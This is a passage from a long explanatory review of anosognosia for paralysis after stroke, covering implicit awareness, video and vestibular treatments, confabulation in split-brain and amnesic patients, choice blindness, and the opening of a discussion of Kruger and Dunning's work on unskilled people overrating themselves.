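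Much of the evidence for several mechanisms is that certain deficits occur together, but this may be because large strokes damage many neighbouring areas. A patient may lack sensation, neglect the left side and be unaware of the paralysis because the same artery supplied all the damaged tissue, even if only one of the lesions causes the unawareness. In the Swiss study, lesion size had a correlation of 0.57 with unawareness at one week. This weakens the simple correlations between deficits, but the case for several mechanisms still stands, because in the study of 174 patients several connections were still needed to explain the unawareness after adjusting for lesion size.

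A single damaged comparator is the harder explanation to defend, because it doesn't account for the patients who admit a failure and then predict success, or for the overconfident guesses in the riddles. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, who favour the comparator as an explanation of illusory movement, concede that it leaves out the emotional and delusional side of the condition. Most likely, the damaged comparator explains why a patient feels the arm move, and something else explains why the patient goes on believing it moved.

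If different combinations of deficits can cause anosognosia because one deficit can substitute for another, an unaware patient with little loss of proprioception should have more severe deficits elsewhere. Vocat and colleagues found instead that unaware patients with milder sensory loss had no worse neglect than the rest, and those with milder neglect had no worse sensory loss. But the groups had only two to six patients, too few to settle the matter. The tests also did not directly measure how well patients revise beliefs, and the two-factor theory predicts that patients whose senses were largely intact would be impaired at this. Giving the rubber-hand test and the riddles to the same patients would show whether the two failures always occur together.

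## Do patients know at some level, and what restores awareness?

In 1988 House and Hodges showed photographs of people with and without physical disabilities to a woman who denied that she was paralysed. She could tell which of them had trouble moving, and when asked who was most like her, she chose a person in a wheelchair. Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, cites the case as a sign of partial knowledge.

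A denial like this woman's could have any of three causes. The information that the arm does not move may be absent, because the stroke has cut off sensation and nothing else in the brain has registered the failure. It may be present but unavailable to report, so that it affects what patients do but they cannot draw on it to answer a question. Or patients may be able to report the information and still reject it, as someone can repeat a doctor's diagnosis without believing it. The three cases lead to different expectations:

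| State of the information | Indirect signs, such as slowed responses | Answers to questions | What ought to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | Plain denial | New information, by a route that still works |
| Present but unreportable | Yes | Plain denial | Better access to what is already there |
| Reportable but rejected | Yes | Can state the evidence, or what others think, but does not accept it | A reason to give the evidence more weight |

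### Signs of knowledge in patients who deny

Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, looked for indirect signs of awareness by measuring how words related to paralysis affected patients' response times. Patients who knew they were paralysed responded faster when these words appeared, while patients with anosognosia responded more slowly. Nardone and colleagues think the patients had learned to connect these words with themselves since the stroke, and they compare the slowing to repression, in which people keep a painful thought out of consciousness.

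The slowing shows that the words affected these patients, but it does not show what they knew. Doctors and relatives repeatedly ask stroke patients about their limbs, and after days of that, a word like "paralysed" might trouble even someone who sincerely thinks it does not apply.

In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues asked seven patients with anosognosia and seven who knew of their paralysis to complete sentences while avoiding the obvious ending. Some sentences concerned deficits like the patients' own, some dealt with other unpleasant subjects, and some were neutral. The deficit sentences, more than the other unpleasant ones, slowed the unaware patients relative to the aware group, so a general sensitivity to bad news cannot explain the result. Yet when the unaware patients rated how well each sentence described them, they denied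 that the deficit sentences did. Six of the seven showed this split individually. The experiment does not rule out an effect of repeated questioning.

The seventh patient may really have lacked the information. His stroke had damaged more of the brain's surface, mostly at the front, than the other six patients' strokes had.

Moro and colleagues studied actions instead of words in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011). Of their twelve patients with anosognosia, five showed implicit awareness, behaving in ways that contradicted their denials. Three grew more willing to admit the paralysis when they tried to perform an action. Patients without implicit awareness tended to have damage to deep white matter, whereas the one patient without it in the sentence experiment had damage nearer the surface. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in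 *Restoring awareness*, point out that both studies were small and that one measured responses to words and the other behaviour. The lesions therefore do not yet show where in the brain the unreported knowledge might be.

Tasks that normally need two hands offer another test. Someone with two working hands lifts a wide tray by both ends, while someone who knows that one hand is useless puts the good hand under the middle. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe patients who deny their paralysis yet avoid such tasks or adapt to them. But people can learn a one-handed grip in therapy, or after dropping a few things, without concluding that they are paralysed. Reaching for one end of the tray is ambiguous too, since a patient may do it out of lifelong habit.

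In the 1990s, Ramachandran tested a patient who denied that her left arm was paralysed. He injected the arm with harmless salt water and told her it was an anaesthetic that would paralyse the arm for a while. She then agreed that the arm would not move. She may have had the information all along and been able to admit it once it came with an unthreatening explanation, or she may have believed what a doctor told her about his injection. A single case cannot show which explanation is right.

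*Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, a review of such findings, concludes that psychological defence is part of the condition. It cites signs of unreported knowledge, fluctuating awareness, and the effects of psychotherapy and of presenting the paralysis in a less distressing way. But unreported knowledge is weak evidence of defence. If the stroke had cut the connection between the processes that register the paralysis and those that produce speech, patients would also respond slowly to words about paralysis and deny that the words applied to them, even if they had no motive for denial. Esposito, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Selective Attention*, propose a roughly similar mechanism, in which circuits deep in the brain continue to learn which stimuli matter and prompt reactions without awareness. Much of their evidence comes from monkeys and from patients with other disorders,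 so it shows only that such learning is possible.

Differing definitions of "aware" also cause some confusion. Beccherle and colleagues define awareness as something people can express "explicitly or implicitly". Moro's five patients were partly aware of their paralysis by that definition, but not by the standard of the bedside interview.

### What would the physiotherapist say?

Some patients judge paralysis better in other people than in themselves. In a 2004 study by Marcel and colleagues, patients rated how well they, or another paralysed person, could do tasks that need both hands or both legs. Between 15% and 50% of the unaware patients with right-hemisphere damage overrated themselves more than the other person. Other patients also fail to recognise paralysis in someone else. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran seated someone who acted paralysed next to three patients with anosognosia,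 and two of them denied that person's paralysis as well. In a similar comparison by Moro's group, four of eleven patients were unaware only of their own paralysis, and seven were also unaware of the other person's.

*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) reports a different experiment, in which patients were always asked about their own paralysis but from different points of view. The researchers compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 without. Those with anosognosia acknowledged more of their paralysis when asked for a third person's opinion of them.

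Besharati's thesis describes in detail an experiment of the same size and design, very probably the same one. In the first-person version, patients answered three general questions, such as whether they could move the left arm as normal, and rated themselves on seven actions, including clapping, shuffling cards and climbing a ladder. In the third-person version, they answered as they thought their physiotherapist would. The highest score, 100, meant complete unawareness. The median score of the anosognosic patients fell from 59 in the first person to 46 in the third. The aware patients scored 8 and 5, a difference too small to be reliable.

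The improvement is real, but the patients remained far less aware than the comparison group. It may also show less than it seems to, because a patient can know that the physiotherapist thinks the arm is paralysed and consider the physiotherapist mistaken. One of Besharati's patients, whom she calls ED, said of her stroke that the doctors "must be right", but added that she was not so sure herself. Hers is the clearest example of the third case, in which a patient can report the information but rejects it.

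Earlier tests had found that patients with anosognosia are unusually bad at seeing things from another person's point of view, so skill at this cannot explain their better answers in the third person. When the patients watched a 40-second film of someone who could not move the left arm or leg, they also rated that person no more accurately in the third person than in the first. In this second experiment, the unaware patients did somewhat worse than the aware ones, though not reliably.

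### Recovery after watching a video

In 2009 Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman reported the first treatment that seemed to end anosognosia permanently. Their patient, LM, was a 76-year-old woman whose left side was completely paralysed. She claimed she could walk and clap, and described walking around the ward and dressing herself, neither of which she had done. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis, then played 90 seconds of it back to her. According to Besharati and colleagues, she said immediately afterwards that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later. Her scores on tests of thinking and memory had not changed, but her depression score was now above average.

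Moving the paralysed arm to a patient's good side seldom restores awareness, so LM needed more than a view of the arm. Unlike an ordinary look at the arm, the film showed her as another person would see her, and she watched it when she was not trying to move. The second difference matters if an intention to move misleads patients, as in the rubber-hand experiment. With one patient and one film, the researchers could not tell which difference was responsible.

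Besharati tried the method on two more patients. ED, the woman who doubted her doctors, watched films of herself in five sessions. Besharati scored her awareness before and after each session on a ten-question scale that runs from 0 (fully aware) to 10 (fully unaware). Seven unaware patients had earlier averaged 5.6 on this scale, and seven aware patients had averaged 1.0.

| Days after stroke | Limb in question | Score before the film | Score after the film |
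|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Arm | 8 | 4.5 |
| 20 | Arm | About 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 41 | Leg | Above 7 | 4 |
| 42 | Leg | 6 | 4 |
| 57 | Leg | 5 | 1 |

Each viewing improved her awareness immediately, but most of the gains shrank within days. The day after the second session, her score for the arm was back at 5. By day 41 it was 0, although she had watched no film in the meantime, so the arm may have recovered by itself.

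The leg provides better evidence for the treatment. Her score for it stayed high for six weeks, even while her awareness of the arm recovered, and dropped only after she watched films that included the leg. Meanwhile, she blamed her failure to walk on bed rails and on the chair. When asked after the first of these films whether she could get out of bed without help, she replied, "No I can't, yet I think I can." The day after the last session her score for the leg was 1, and she showed no anosognosia for either limb in an interview 82 days after the stroke.

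ED's distress makes it unlikely that she had merely learned the expected replies. She cried after several sessions and asked what she would do if she couldn't get out of the chair. Besharati offered emotional support each time, and waited two weeks after the second film of the leg before showing her another. Support and rapport were therefore part of the treatment, and nobody has yet separated their effect from that of the film.

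The second patient, FG, was a 70-year-old retired builder who still denied his paralysis 72 days after the stroke and said he was in hospital for his back. He watched himself and another person on video in a single session, and his awareness also improved immediately. Few patients are still unaware so late, so he is unlikely to have recovered that day by chance.

The timing therefore supports an immediate effect in all three patients. It is much less certain that the films caused the lasting recovery. Besharati and colleagues cite reviews in which roughly 30% of patients stay unaware beyond the first phase after the stroke, so about 70% recover without any special treatment. If LM and ED each had a 70% chance of recovering without the films, the chance that both would recover was 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Researchers are also more likely to write up a patient who recovers after watching a film than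 one who does not.

A larger trial studied a different kind of unawareness, in schizophrenia. In 2012 David and colleagues showed 21 patients videos of themselves and 19 patients videos of an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. If the same holds after a stroke, seeing oneself may not be what restores awareness. A trial for anosognosia would have to compare videos of the patient, videos of someone else and ordinary care, and follow everyone for months.

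### Criticism and cold water

Negative feedback on an unrelated task can also make patients more aware. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a sentence-completion test given to eight unaware and eight aware patients. The first half was easy, and the examiner praised their answers. The second half was hard because patients had to supply a word that did not fit, and the examiner told them they were doing badly. Before and after each half, patients answered seven questions about their movement, scoring a point for each fully unaware answer.

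After the criticism, the anosognosic patients improved by an average of 2.55 points out of 7, compared with 0.75 for the others. Praise did not improve their awareness. One woman had insisted that she could move her arm and that she had just clapped. After the criticism, she tried to tie a knot and said, "no, I can't do that." The effect was gone when the researchers retested the patients one to three days later.

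The design has several weaknesses. Criticism always came second and with the harder task, although two extra patients who did the halves in reverse order also improved only after criticism. The aware patients had less room to improve because most of their answers were already correct, and the researchers excluded one of them because that patient's score had changed far more than the others'. The criticism may also have made patients more modest about everything. The researchers found no consistent effect on spatial neglect or patients' awareness of it, but they checked only three people, one of whom had anosognosia.

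The experiment does not settle whether denial is a defence. Criticism might weaken a defence by making sadness harder to avoid, or strengthen it by giving the patient more to defend against, so either result could have fit the theory. The researchers suggest that patients can feel negative emotions but have trouble connecting them with their own bodies, and that criticism from someone else makes that connection for them.

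In 1987, Cappa and colleagues reported that running cold water into the ear canal could make anosognosia disappear for a short time, and others have since observed the same effect. The water cools the fluid in the balance organ, which then sends the brain signals as if the head were turning. In 2012, Beschin and colleagues tried three other kinds of stimulation on five patients with severe anosognosia and neglect, and only one became more aware, again briefly.

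A remission within minutes shows that the stroke has not destroyed everything that awareness of the paralysis requires. The water may release knowledge that patients already had, or it may give them new information about the arm. The second is possible because the same procedure can also restore lost sensation, reduce neglect and return the feeling that a limb is one's own, as Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) note in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*. A remission is therefore compatible with any of the three cases.

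Bottini and colleagues also describe a man whose awareness improved while a weak electric current passed through his scalp over the right premotor cortex. It improved only when he tried to perform an action with his eyes open, not when his eyes were closed or when he judged actions he had not attempted. The current seems to have helped him notice a failure as it happened without changing what he believed about his arm in general. LM, by contrast, changed her mind while watching the film, when she was not trying to move.

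## Why do patients with a divided brain or amnesia give false explanations?

Some patients with anosognosia fail to notice their paralysis and also give false accounts of what they did or why they could not move. LM, who recovered after watching a film of herself, had earlier described walks around the ward that never took place, and ED blamed the bed rails when she could not walk. Neurologists call such statements confabulation, a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive or knowing that it is false.

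Coltheart, Langdon and McKay explain in *Delusional Belief* that "confabulation" traditionally meant only an unintended falsification of memory in someone whose memory was impaired by brain disease. They point out that one could also treat confabulations as delusions about one's own past, and anosognosia as the delusion that one is not ill. The borders between confabulation, delusion and anosognosia are therefore partly a matter of convention.

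Clinicians distinguish confabulations by what sets them off. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the distinction to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated "confabulation of embarrassment", which seems to cover a gap in memory, from dream-like stories that arise on their own. Kopelman later introduced the terms used today, provoked and spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a question or memory test, and healthy people sometimes produce them. A spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting, and in the most severe form patients act on it. Patients who confabulate have "a great feeling of rightness" and strongly resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

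It is often hard to prove that someone's explanation of their own action is false, since only they seem able to know the reason. Experiments on people with a divided brain avoid this difficulty because the experimenter sets up the cause of the action and so knows what it is.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Patients seemed remarkably normal afterwards, and only special tests showed what they had lost.

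The tests rely on the layout of the visual system, which LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) describe in *A little history goes a long way*. Information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes to the left hemisphere. Normally the corpus callosum passes this information across, so both hemispheres soon have all of it. Cutting the corpus callosum stops most of this exchange. In most people speech depends on the left hemisphere, so a patient can name a picture that appears on the right but not one that appears on the left. The left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, can still point to the matching object.

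Outside the laboratory, patients move their eyes, so both hemispheres receive the whole scene. To prevent this, experimenters ask the patient to stare at a dot. Then they show the picture for a quarter of a second or less, which is too short for the eyes to move to it.

The best-known patient, P.S., was a right-handed boy who had the operation in January 1976. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, found that he could use Scrabble letters to answer questions shown only to his right hemisphere. When they said "Who…?" aloud and flashed the words "are you" to the left of the dot, he spelled "Paul". When they asked in the same way which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman. On each of these trials he could not say what the flashed words were, which is good evidence that they had not reached the hemisphere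 that controlled his speech.

In the test that made P.S. famous, Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed two pictures at once. A chicken's claw on the right went to his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left went to his right hemisphere. He then had to point to the cards that matched what he had seen. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* notes that the cards stayed in view and both hemispheres received all of them. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

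Both choices were sensible, because a chicken goes with a claw and a shovel goes with snow. But when the experimenter asked why he had chosen them, P.S. had to answer using his left hemisphere, which had received no information about the snow. In a note published by The Planetary Society, Gazzaniga reports that P.S. said the claw went with the chicken, and added that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

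The reply fits all the information P.S. could use when speaking, which included the claw, the chicken card, the shovel card and the sight of his own left hand pointing at the shovel. Only the snow scene was missing, and he gave no sign of noticing that.

LeDoux and Gazzaniga got similar answers with commands. They flashed "stand up" to the left of the dot, and P.S. stood up. When they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

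### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga explained these answers by proposing that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces explanations for a person's actions, whatever caused them. On this hypothesis everyone has an interpreter, and P.S. differed only in lacking a crucial fact. Many processes in a healthy brain also influence behaviour without the person's awareness. LeDoux and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a running explanation helps people experience themselves as one mind despite this.

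An early version of the hypothesis drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when what happens doesn't match what they expect, and try to remove the mismatch. On this account, P.S. noticed that his body had done something he had not started, and explaining it relieved his discomfort. But this requires him to have noticed that something was wrong before he explained it, and he may never have done so. People often infer someone else's reasons from the circumstances, and P.S. may have inferred his own in the same way, without any discomfort. His calm manner favours this simpler account, but only weakly, because a successful explanation would also leave him calm.

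These exchanges show that a person can give a fluent but false reason for an action when the real reason is unavailable to speech, but they are weaker evidence about the interpreter. One reply cannot show how often P.S. answered this way, how often he said he did not know, or how sure he was. A cooperative patient might guess when an experimenter asks "Why did you do that?", because the question suggests that there was a reason, and if P.S. knew he was guessing, he was not confabulating.

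Spoken answers also cannot show that only the left hemisphere interprets. The right hemisphere usually cannot produce speech, so spoken answers would not reveal an interpreter there. Paul Corballis has proposed a right-hemisphere interpreter for vision.

Most split-brain research rests on about a dozen people, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, and full operations are now rare. LeDoux and colleagues warned in 1977 that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does, since no other split-brain patient then known had so much language on that side. His childhood seizures had begun in the left temporal lobe, which may have led language to develop on the right as well. Myers (1984) considered split-brain patients reasonably representative of the normal brain, because both hemispheres were intact and surgeons had operated well after normal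 development, but listed as reasons for doubt the small samples, the differences between individuals and the long-term epilepsy.

### How divided is a divided brain?

The story of the shovel assumes that the snow scene stayed in the right hemisphere. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook view that the two hemispheres are sealed off from each other. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, reports that Pinto's patient could indicate whether and where something had appeared, for any position in view, with either hand or in words, and that other patients can too. The reviewers therefore suggest that when patients in earlier studies said they had seen "nothing" on the left, some may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

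Pinto's group also found that the side on which a picture appeared greatly affected the patient's performance, but the way he responded did not. He was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. His perception was divided, but control of his responses seemed unified. Pinto and his colleagues took this as evidence that one conscious person may remain after the operation, receiving information that the brain no longer combines.

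The critics accepted much of the behaviour but disputed its cause. Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres can inform each other through cues, such as slight movements of the eyes or face. In an older demonstration of cueing, MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit on the left to a patient named Joe and trained him to guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower". He reached the right number, although he may have known it all along and had trouble saying it. Michael Corballis and colleagues proposed instead that information crosses through connections deep in the brain, which surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, which might explain why the choice of hand mattered so little.

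De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two, but newer work has made the anatomy clearer. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) gave four patients the same bedside tests of vision, touch, language and spatial skill. They counted a patient as disconnected on a task if the patient succeeded when one hemisphere could do it alone but performed at chance when it required both. The three patients with a fully cut corpus callosum showed disconnection. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The researchers had expected him to pass only the visual tests, but he showed no disconnection on any test.

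BT's results suggest that a few surviving fibres can be enough to hide the effects of the operation. Time may also have contributed, because researchers first tested him nearly six years after surgery and the others after six to 34 months. P.S. had his operation before MRI could confirm what the surgeon had cut, but his inability to name the flashed words suggests that little information passed between his hemispheres.

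The dispute matters more for theories of consciousness than for confabulation, because either way P.S. explained his choice without access to its cause. Even if he was one person who dimly registered that something had appeared on the left, his answer about the chicken shed did not mention snow.

Split-brain patients generally say that they feel unchanged after the operation. *Visual integration across fixation*, a recent experiment, found that one such patient no longer combined the two halves of his view automatically, though he could still do so deliberately. He was unaware that the automatic process had failed. A deficit can thus go unnoticed without confabulation if the loss produces no sensation and daily life rarely exposes it.

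### Memories from the wrong time

Amnesic patients confabulate about their own lives. Sergei Korsakoff described such patients in the late nineteenth century, and Korsakoff's syndrome is named after him. This severe memory disorder follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. A patient with the syndrome may describe recent events that never happened or mistake the year and the place.

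Damage to the front of the brain can have the same effect without any lack of thiamine. *Get real*, a study of how the brain tells present reality from memory, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery, burst at the base of her frontal lobes. She repeatedly tried to leave because she was convinced her patients were waiting for her. She had once had patients, but the memory no longer applied.

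The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider calls this behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, because patients act on the false belief. *Human Processing of Behaviorally Relevant and Irrelevant Absence of Expected Rewards* locates the damage in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or in areas directly connected with it. Schnider proposes that this region normally filters out memories irrelevant to the present, about 220 to 300 milliseconds after something evokes them. When the filter fails, an old memory feels as if it concerns the present.

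Schnider's group tested the idea with a picture task. Participants see a series of pictures and have to say when one recurs. They then do a second run with the same pictures, but must say only whether a picture has already appeared in that run. In the first run, people can do well by saying yes to anything familiar. In the second, every picture is familiar, so they have to tell whether the familiarity comes from the current run or the previous one. Patients who acted on their confabulations made many more false claims of recurrence in the second run than in the first, while other patients with amnesia did not show this increase.

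The comparison with other amnesic patients distinguishes losing memories from losing track of which ones apply. The review *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* also reports that disorientation is only weakly related to the severity of amnesia, which fits this distinction.

Other researchers place the fault in how patients search their memory and check what they find. To remember last Christmas, for example, a person usually has to pick a starting point, retrieve something, and reject it if it belongs to a different year or makes no sense. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several versions of this view, including those of Burgess and Shallice, Moscovitch and Melo, and Gilboa and colleagues.

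Moscovitch and Melo tested their explanation in 1997 by giving patients a cue word and asking them to describe a related event from their own lives or from history. Patients who confabulated invented details of both kinds. When the experimenters prompted them for more, they produced more true memories and more false ones. Invented history is hard to explain as a personal memory from the wrong time, so the false historical details favour a general fault in searching and checking memory over a fault in a filter that deals only with what is current.

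The two sides partly explain different things. In a review, Schnider objects that most rival theories treat confabulation as something patients say, and set aside their disorientation and what they do. A failed filter explains well why the psychiatrist tried to leave the building and why her belief was made of real memories. It does not easily explain invented history or stories with no basis in the patient's life. Faulty searching and checking explains more kinds of false statement, but a further explanation is needed for why some patients act on theirs and others only say them. A patient with extensive frontal damage may well have both faults.

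An older explanation was that patients fill gaps in their memory on purpose, to avoid embarrassment. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes good evidence against this. When asked who was president of Mexico in 1975, or how they spent March 13, 1985, confabulating patients say they do not know, as most healthy people would. A patient covering up a bad memory would have as much reason to invent answers to these questions as to any others. Confabulations are often pleasant, so wishful thinking may still influence some of them, but patients also produce unpleasant ones.

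Schnider's account and the search-and-check accounts can both explain why these patients still sometimes say "I don't know". A question about an arbitrary day in 1985 brings nothing to mind, so there is no memory to misplace and no candidate answer to check. A question about yesterday brings something to mind, and the patient mistakes it for the answer. These patients can notice when they remember nothing, but have trouble when a false answer comes to mind.

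### Healthy people who explain choices they did not make

People without brain damage also give wrong reasons for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was best. The shoppers preferred the pair at the far right to the pair at the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

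Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't directly observe the causes of their judgements and instead infer them from common-sense theories about what usually causes what. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of a situation often guessed the same causes as the participants. If introspection gave access to the real causes, the participants should have identified them more accurately than the outsiders.

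The stocking study shows less than it may seem to. Someone who felt the pairs from left to right might really have found the last one softest. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of the shopper's experience, and the shopper would be wrong about what caused it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would justify a choice they had never made. They showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants objected on only 13% of these trials, and usually explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

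Later studies report a much wider range of detection rates, partly because they count detections differently. Some count only objections made during the experiment. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* also counts swaps that its 60 participants reported afterwards, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* measures the two separately. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer experiments, one with colour photographs and one with faces.

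| Study | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps identified afterwards | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues, faces | 13% | – | – |
| *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness*, 87 adolescents | 10–11% | 55–58% | – |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, neutral faces | – | – | 34% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, sad faces | – | – | 18% |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 56% | 84% | 92% |
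| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 43% | 72% |

Grassi's group suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected, and they had to explain their choice. Ten never objected, but when the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, these ten identified an average of 6.7 of the 8 swaps. Nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture they had not chosen.

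Those eight people were not confabulating, because they knew that the picture was not theirs. The 87% of swaps that drew no objection in 2005 is therefore only an upper limit on how often people were fooled, and the true rate could be much lower.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original study used. In Grassi's second experiment, the 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They also wrongly picked out about 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped, so a few of the correct identifications were probably lucky guesses. Their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised, widened on the swapped trials, even on those they neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as silent detection. But pupils could also widen because the brain registers a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it, as perhaps happens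 in anosognosic patients who respond slowly to words about paralysis.

Choice blindness is thus probably real for pairs of similar, unfamiliar faces, and much less common when people can easily tell the options apart or care about the result. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. In both of Grassi's experiments, participants were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice. Someone with hardly any preference has little to compare the false outcome with, and can easily find a reason to like either picture.

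The invented reasons may have lasting effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to like a rejected option more after accepting it as their choice. Grassi's group suspect that these people knowingly changed their minds and then partly forgot their original choice.

### How a filled gap hides a deficit

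People who have lost some information usually find out when they try to use it. If they can't recall what they did on Tuesday, they notice the gap and have a reason to check a diary, ask someone or see a doctor. Confabulation hides the gap by filling it with an answer. According to the two-factor theory, a person would keep believing that answer despite later objections only if they also had a fault in evaluating beliefs.

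Confabulation can also mislead other people, as an invented example shows. Two patients are asked 100 questions about the past week, and each remembers the answer to 60. One says "I don't know" to the other 40. The other confabulates on 30 of those 40 and admits ignorance on 10.

| | Leaves blanks | Confabulates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 60 | 90 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 10 |
| Share of answers that are true | 100% | 67% |

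Two patients can have equally bad memories, but one leaves questions about the past week unanswered while the other confabulates answers. Someone with no record of the week can't check the answers, so the more a patient confabulates, the better their memory seems.

If the patient felt less sure of the false answers, a listener could disregard the doubtful ones and be left mostly with true answers. But if the patient feels equally sure of all 90, a third of even the most confident answers will be false. The "great feeling of rightness" that accompanies confabulations suggests that patients are often equally sure of their true and false answers, so the patients also lack this warning. The psychiatrist had no reason to doubt that her patients were waiting, since the belief felt like any other memory of work.

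Patients can fill a gap in memory without meaning to. Confabulators do not seem to be trying to hide a bad memory from others or themselves, but a false answer that comes to mind and feels right hides the loss just as well as a deliberate one would.

Provoked confabulations probably conceal a deficit better than spontaneous ones. A woman who leaves hospital to see patients she no longer has makes her condition obvious to everyone but herself. But if P.S. had pointed to the shovel in an ordinary conversation, his answer about the chicken shed would have satisfied anyone who had not seen the snow scene.

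To expose confabulation, an examiner has to ask about things that the patient should know and the examiner can check, such as what the patient had for breakfast or who visited the day before. Testing whether patients will admit ignorance by asking something nobody could be expected to know, such as a question about March 13, 1985, doesn't reveal the problem, because confabulating patients say "I don't know" to such questions as readily as anyone else.

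## Does low skill stop people from seeing their low skill?

Strokes and amnesia can leave people unaware of their own deficits. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning proposed that an ordinary lack of skill can have a similar effect, so that people who are bad at something fail to notice because they are bad at it. They compared this directly with anosognosia, and Dunning later called it "the anosognosia of everyday life". The "Dunning–Kruger effect" now refers to the finding that low performers overrate themselves most, but psychologists still dispute whether lack of skill is the reason.

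### The double burden

According to Kruger and Dunning, unskilled people carry a double burden. They make mistakes, and the same lack of skill stops them from seeing those mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. In some fields, the knowledge needed to give a right answer is the same knowledge needed to recognise one. Someone who can write a grammatical sentence can use the same rules to spot an ungrammatical one.
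2. Low performers lack much of this knowledge.
3. They therefore give more wrong answers and are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong.
4. People usually choose the answer that seems best to them, so they assume that an answer is right unless they notice something wrong with it.
5. Low performers therefore overrate themselves, and by more than skilled people do.

If this is right, low skill is a purer case of a flaw that hides itself than paralysis is, because the same gap in knowledge would cause both the mistakes and the failure to notice them.

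Kruger and Dunning did not claim that low skill always hides itself. Dunking takes more than knowledge, so basketball coaches can know what a good dunk looks like and also know that they can't do one. A bad golfer can tell a shot was poor from where the ball lands. People also need to know enough to come up with a plausible answer before they overrate themselves, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

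The weakest step in the argument is the one from failing to spot mistakes to overrating oneself. People who cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones might doubt the right ones as readily as they trust the wrong ones. A student who knows she is guessing, for example, has no reason to think she did well. The argument holds only when people's wrong answers look right to them, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

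### What Kruger and Dunning found

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University undergraduates on four tasks. In the first, 65 students rated how funny thirty jokes were, and the researchers scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Another 45 students answered twenty logic questions from a preparation guide for law school admission, and 84 judged the grammar of twenty sentences. In the last task, 140 students solved ten card problems. In a typical problem, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule and nothing behind the 7 could.

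The students then guessed their percentile, meaning the share of their fellow students who ranked below them. On the jokes, the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 58th. The other three tests gave similar results:

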